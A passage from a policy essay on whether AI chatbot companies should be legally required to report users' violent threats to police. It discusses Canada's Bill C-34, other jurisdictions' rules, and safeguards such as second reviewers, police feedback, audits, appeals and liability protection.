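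British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it lacked a requirement for AI companies to report violent content to police, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She said the federal minister, Marc Miller, had told her the government preferred guidelines on what companies should report. By September she had also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

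Other critics fear that the bill will cause too many reports. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which campaigns against the bill, argues in the Epoch Times that vague duties and heavy penalties will push companies to be safe by sending police "false positives". The regulator could fine a company up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

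This argument is overstated. Neilson writes that section 51 makes companies refer conversations to crisis services, which he thinks could include the police, but the section only requires the chatbot to direct the user to those services and doesn't mention sending them the conversation. Section 58 contains no duty to notify the police, so a company couldn't break it by failing to do so. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that companies could also defend themselves by showing that they had been diligent.

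But Neilson may be right that companies will be pushed to report more users. Section 52 lets the government add measures by regulation for users who express violent intentions, and its wording seems broad enough to include a duty to notify police. DLA Piper also warns that published safety plans could help plaintiffs bring class actions if a company's measures prove inadequate. A company might therefore loosen its criteria for reporting users before publishing them, to avoid later claims that they were too strict. Publishing the number of mistaken reports as well would give it a reason to avoid making them.

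The bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee on December 5, 2026, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments pass. MediaPolicy.ca expects the main disputes to be over the age ban and the definition of hate, so the police provisions may get little attention.

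Even if the bill passes quickly, the first compulsory count of police notifications is unlikely before 2028. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition MP who told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating.

### Making reports compulsory

EU law already requires companies to report suspected threats to life, though the duty may not cover chatbots, and the biggest platforms in Germany have made few direct reports under it. Britain's Online Safety Act requires companies to report child sexual exploitation, but not threats of violence in general.

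*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) was following 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states by March 18. It had a label for bills that require emergency reports to law enforcement, but none of the 18 bills in its public table had that label. Most of those 18 had passed at least one chamber, and six were already law. The strongest American demands for a duty to report have come from elsewhere, including from Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, and, in effect, from the plaintiffs suing OpenAI.

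A law could work fairly well if it required companies to notify police only when a reviewer found a serious threat to kill or injure an identifiable person. Companies should already be referring most of those users, so the law would add few mistaken reports, and it would protect people like the woman in the Florida stalking case when a company would otherwise fail to report. However, the Tumbler Ridge account might not have met this test, and legislators responding to that shooting will want a law that would have covered it.

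A duty to report any sign of violent intent would be much worse. The company would report almost everyone its reviewers were unsure about, as banks do in Takáts's model when fines are too high. The police would then have to find the serious cases themselves.

With either kind of duty, lawmakers must also decide whether to require companies to look for threats. Companies that must report only what they find have a reason to look less. But if a US law also required them to search conversations, courts might treat them as government agents, who generally need a warrant to search. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude the evidence. Federal child-abuse law avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search.

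Canada might face a similar challenge. Bill C-34 contains no reporting duty, but Department of Justice Canada's statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, *Bill C-34* (2026), still lists protection against unreasonable search among the main rights involved.

### Other safeguards

Companies and police could adopt most of the following measures without waiting for a new law.

| Measure | What it would mainly fix | Main cost | Harm it would leave untouched |
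|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum contents for a referral | Reports that police can't use | Police see more private messages | Complete reports about harmless people |
| Second reviewer with clinical training | Misread jokes, fiction and distress | Some real threats dismissed | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
| Trusted contact or crisis line first | Unnecessary police visits | Delay, or a warning to the wrong person | Attacks by people who refuse help |
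| Feedback from police | Companies not knowing when they were wrong | Officers' time | Dangerous people nobody reported |
| Independent audit | Careless or biased decisions | More strangers reading private chats | Damage already done to a user |
| Notice and appeal after clearance | Lost accounts and lasting suspicion | Staff time, and some risk of alerting a suspect | The police visit or arrest itself |
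| Liability protection | Pressure to report doubtful cases | Some victims can't recover damages | Honest mistakes |

A complete referral would include the relevant conversation with the chatbot's replies, the times of the messages, and the internet connection they came from. It would also explain why the reviewer thinks the user is dangerous, mention any sign that the user might be joking or writing fiction, and state how sure the company is that the user typed the messages. The lawyer for the Brazilian farmer says police there received only half of the conversation, and San Francisco police had to rely on Anthropic's summary of one user's threat. In an emergency, a company could send what it has and supply the rest within a day.

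### Would a second reviewer help?

OpenAI already consults mental health and behavioral experts in difficult cases, and it could afford to have an expert review every referral. At about 200 referrals a quarter, an hour on each would take one person five weeks of full-time work. The greater drawback is that the expert would sometimes dismiss a real threat.

In the earlier illustrative calculation, strict reviewers referred 72 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones each week. Suppose a second reviewer correctly dismisses 70% of the harmless people. If each mistaken referral costs $100,000, this saves $70 million a week. But each correct referral was worth $20 million in the same example, so the second reviewer has to keep at least 95% of the dangerous people, and dismissing four of the 72 would do more harm than good. If a mistaken referral costs only $10,000, dismissing a single dangerous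 person outweighs the savings.

The violence-prediction tools that Fazel and colleagues studied cleared only 36% of the people who did not become violent, and still missed 8% of those who did. Clinicians reading chat logs could do better than those tools, but nobody has shown that they do. They might be more useful advising on the response than vetoing reports. For example, they could recommend a crisis line for one user, and tell police that another seems psychotic and may panic if several officers arrive.

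### Trusted contacts and crisis lines

A company could let users name someone it may contact if it is worried about them. A sister, for example, can often tell in one phone call whether a message was a joke, and she can check on the user in person so that armed police don't have to. This would work best for suicidal users.

Alerting a trusted contact is much riskier when a user threatens other people, because the contact could be the target. Many people would name a partner or parent, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed her mother and half-brother before she went to the school. A contact may also tell the user that the company has noticed him. Companies should use trusted contacts for threats of violence only if the conversation makes clear that the contact is safe. They should still go straight to the police when someone describes an attack that he may carry out soon.

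### Finding out which reports were wrong

Police could tell companies what happened by ticking one of a few boxes for each referral. The boxes might be "person not identified," "already covered by another report," "no sign of danger found," "danger found and acted on," and "investigation still open." An arrest alone shouldn't count as proof of danger. Germany doesn't tell its federal police the outcomes of referrals, to limit the sharing of personal data, but a company could learn a lot from monthly totals that name nobody.

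This would take little police time at present. If an officer spent 15 minutes on each of OpenAI's roughly 200 quarterly referrals, the work would take 50 hours a quarter. A single quarter could also produce a useful result. If police found no sign of danger in 60% of 200 cases, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to conclude that most referrals were mistaken. Police will sometimes misjudge people too, so the company should treat the result as an estimate.

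An independent auditor could check whether the company followed its own criteria and treated similar messages alike. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* would have a new Commission audit companies' compliance. These audits may show only that a company filed the right plan, since the bill sets no standard for a good referral. The bill would also let the Commission give accredited researchers access to companies' data, which might allow a more thorough study if the data include referrals.

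Audits will be much better at finding mistaken referrals than missed threats. In the illustrative calculation, the reviewers dismissed about 99,000 flagged users each week, 18 of whom were dangerous. An auditor who read dismissed cases at random would need to read about 5,500 to find one dangerous user, which would take more than 11 weeks of full-time work at five minutes per case. Auditors could reduce the work by focusing on the cases that worried reviewers most, but they would then learn little about people the reviewers dismissed too quickly.

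### Notice and appeal

Feedback from police would also let the company repair some of the damage from a mistaken report. Once police close a case without finding a danger, the company could tell the user what it reported, return his data, reconsider any ban and remove the warning from his record. The police could add a note to their file so that officers who receive a second report don't treat the first as confirmation.

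The San Francisco father would have benefited from this, but his case suggests that appealing to the same company won't always be enough. EU law lets users of online platforms take some disputes over account bans to an independent body, but its decisions don't bind the company, and chatbots may not qualify as online platforms.

Some people whom police clear will still be dangerous, and a letter notifying them could make them more secretive or angrier at someone they threatened. Police should be able to delay a notice if they have a specific reason, but not indefinitely, or hardly anyone would receive one.

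### Protecting reasonable decisions

Liability rules could reduce the pressure to report doubtful cases. US disclosure law already protects companies that make honest mistakes when reporting someone in an emergency. A company has much less protection if it reasonably decides not to report a user who later attacks someone, so new protection would matter most in those cases.

California similarly limits therapists' liability. Victims can sue a therapist for failing to protect them only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and the therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn that person and the police. A similar rule could keep AI companies liable for ignoring explicit threats while protecting them in vaguer cases.

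In the earlier hypothetical, the public benefited from a referral if the user had at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking, but a company that faced a $100 million loss and paid $1,000 per referral had a reason to report at 1 in 100,000. To raise the company's threshold to the public's, the law would have to cut its expected loss to $2 million. The law could instead charge the company for each referral, as Takáts suggested for banks, but the company's total cost per referral would have to rise to $50,000. Small companies might then ignore real threats or stop scanning, so reducing liability seems the better choice.

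But a company with no liability would have little reason to look for threats or investigate them properly. Protection from liability should therefore depend on whether the company scanned conversations, had a person review the flags, recorded the reasons for each decision and sent usable information when it did report someone. Scanning would then be legally safer than not scanning, and employees could record a good reason for not reporting someone without worrying that a prosecutor might read it.

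Under this protection, a family could lose someone to an attack by a user whom a more cautious reviewer would have reported, and be unable to sue because the decision not to report was reasonable at the time. Courts would also have to judge that decision knowing that an attack followed, which makes warning signs look more obvious than they did before. A public compensation fund could help such families without encouraging companies to report everyone who might conceivably be dangerous.
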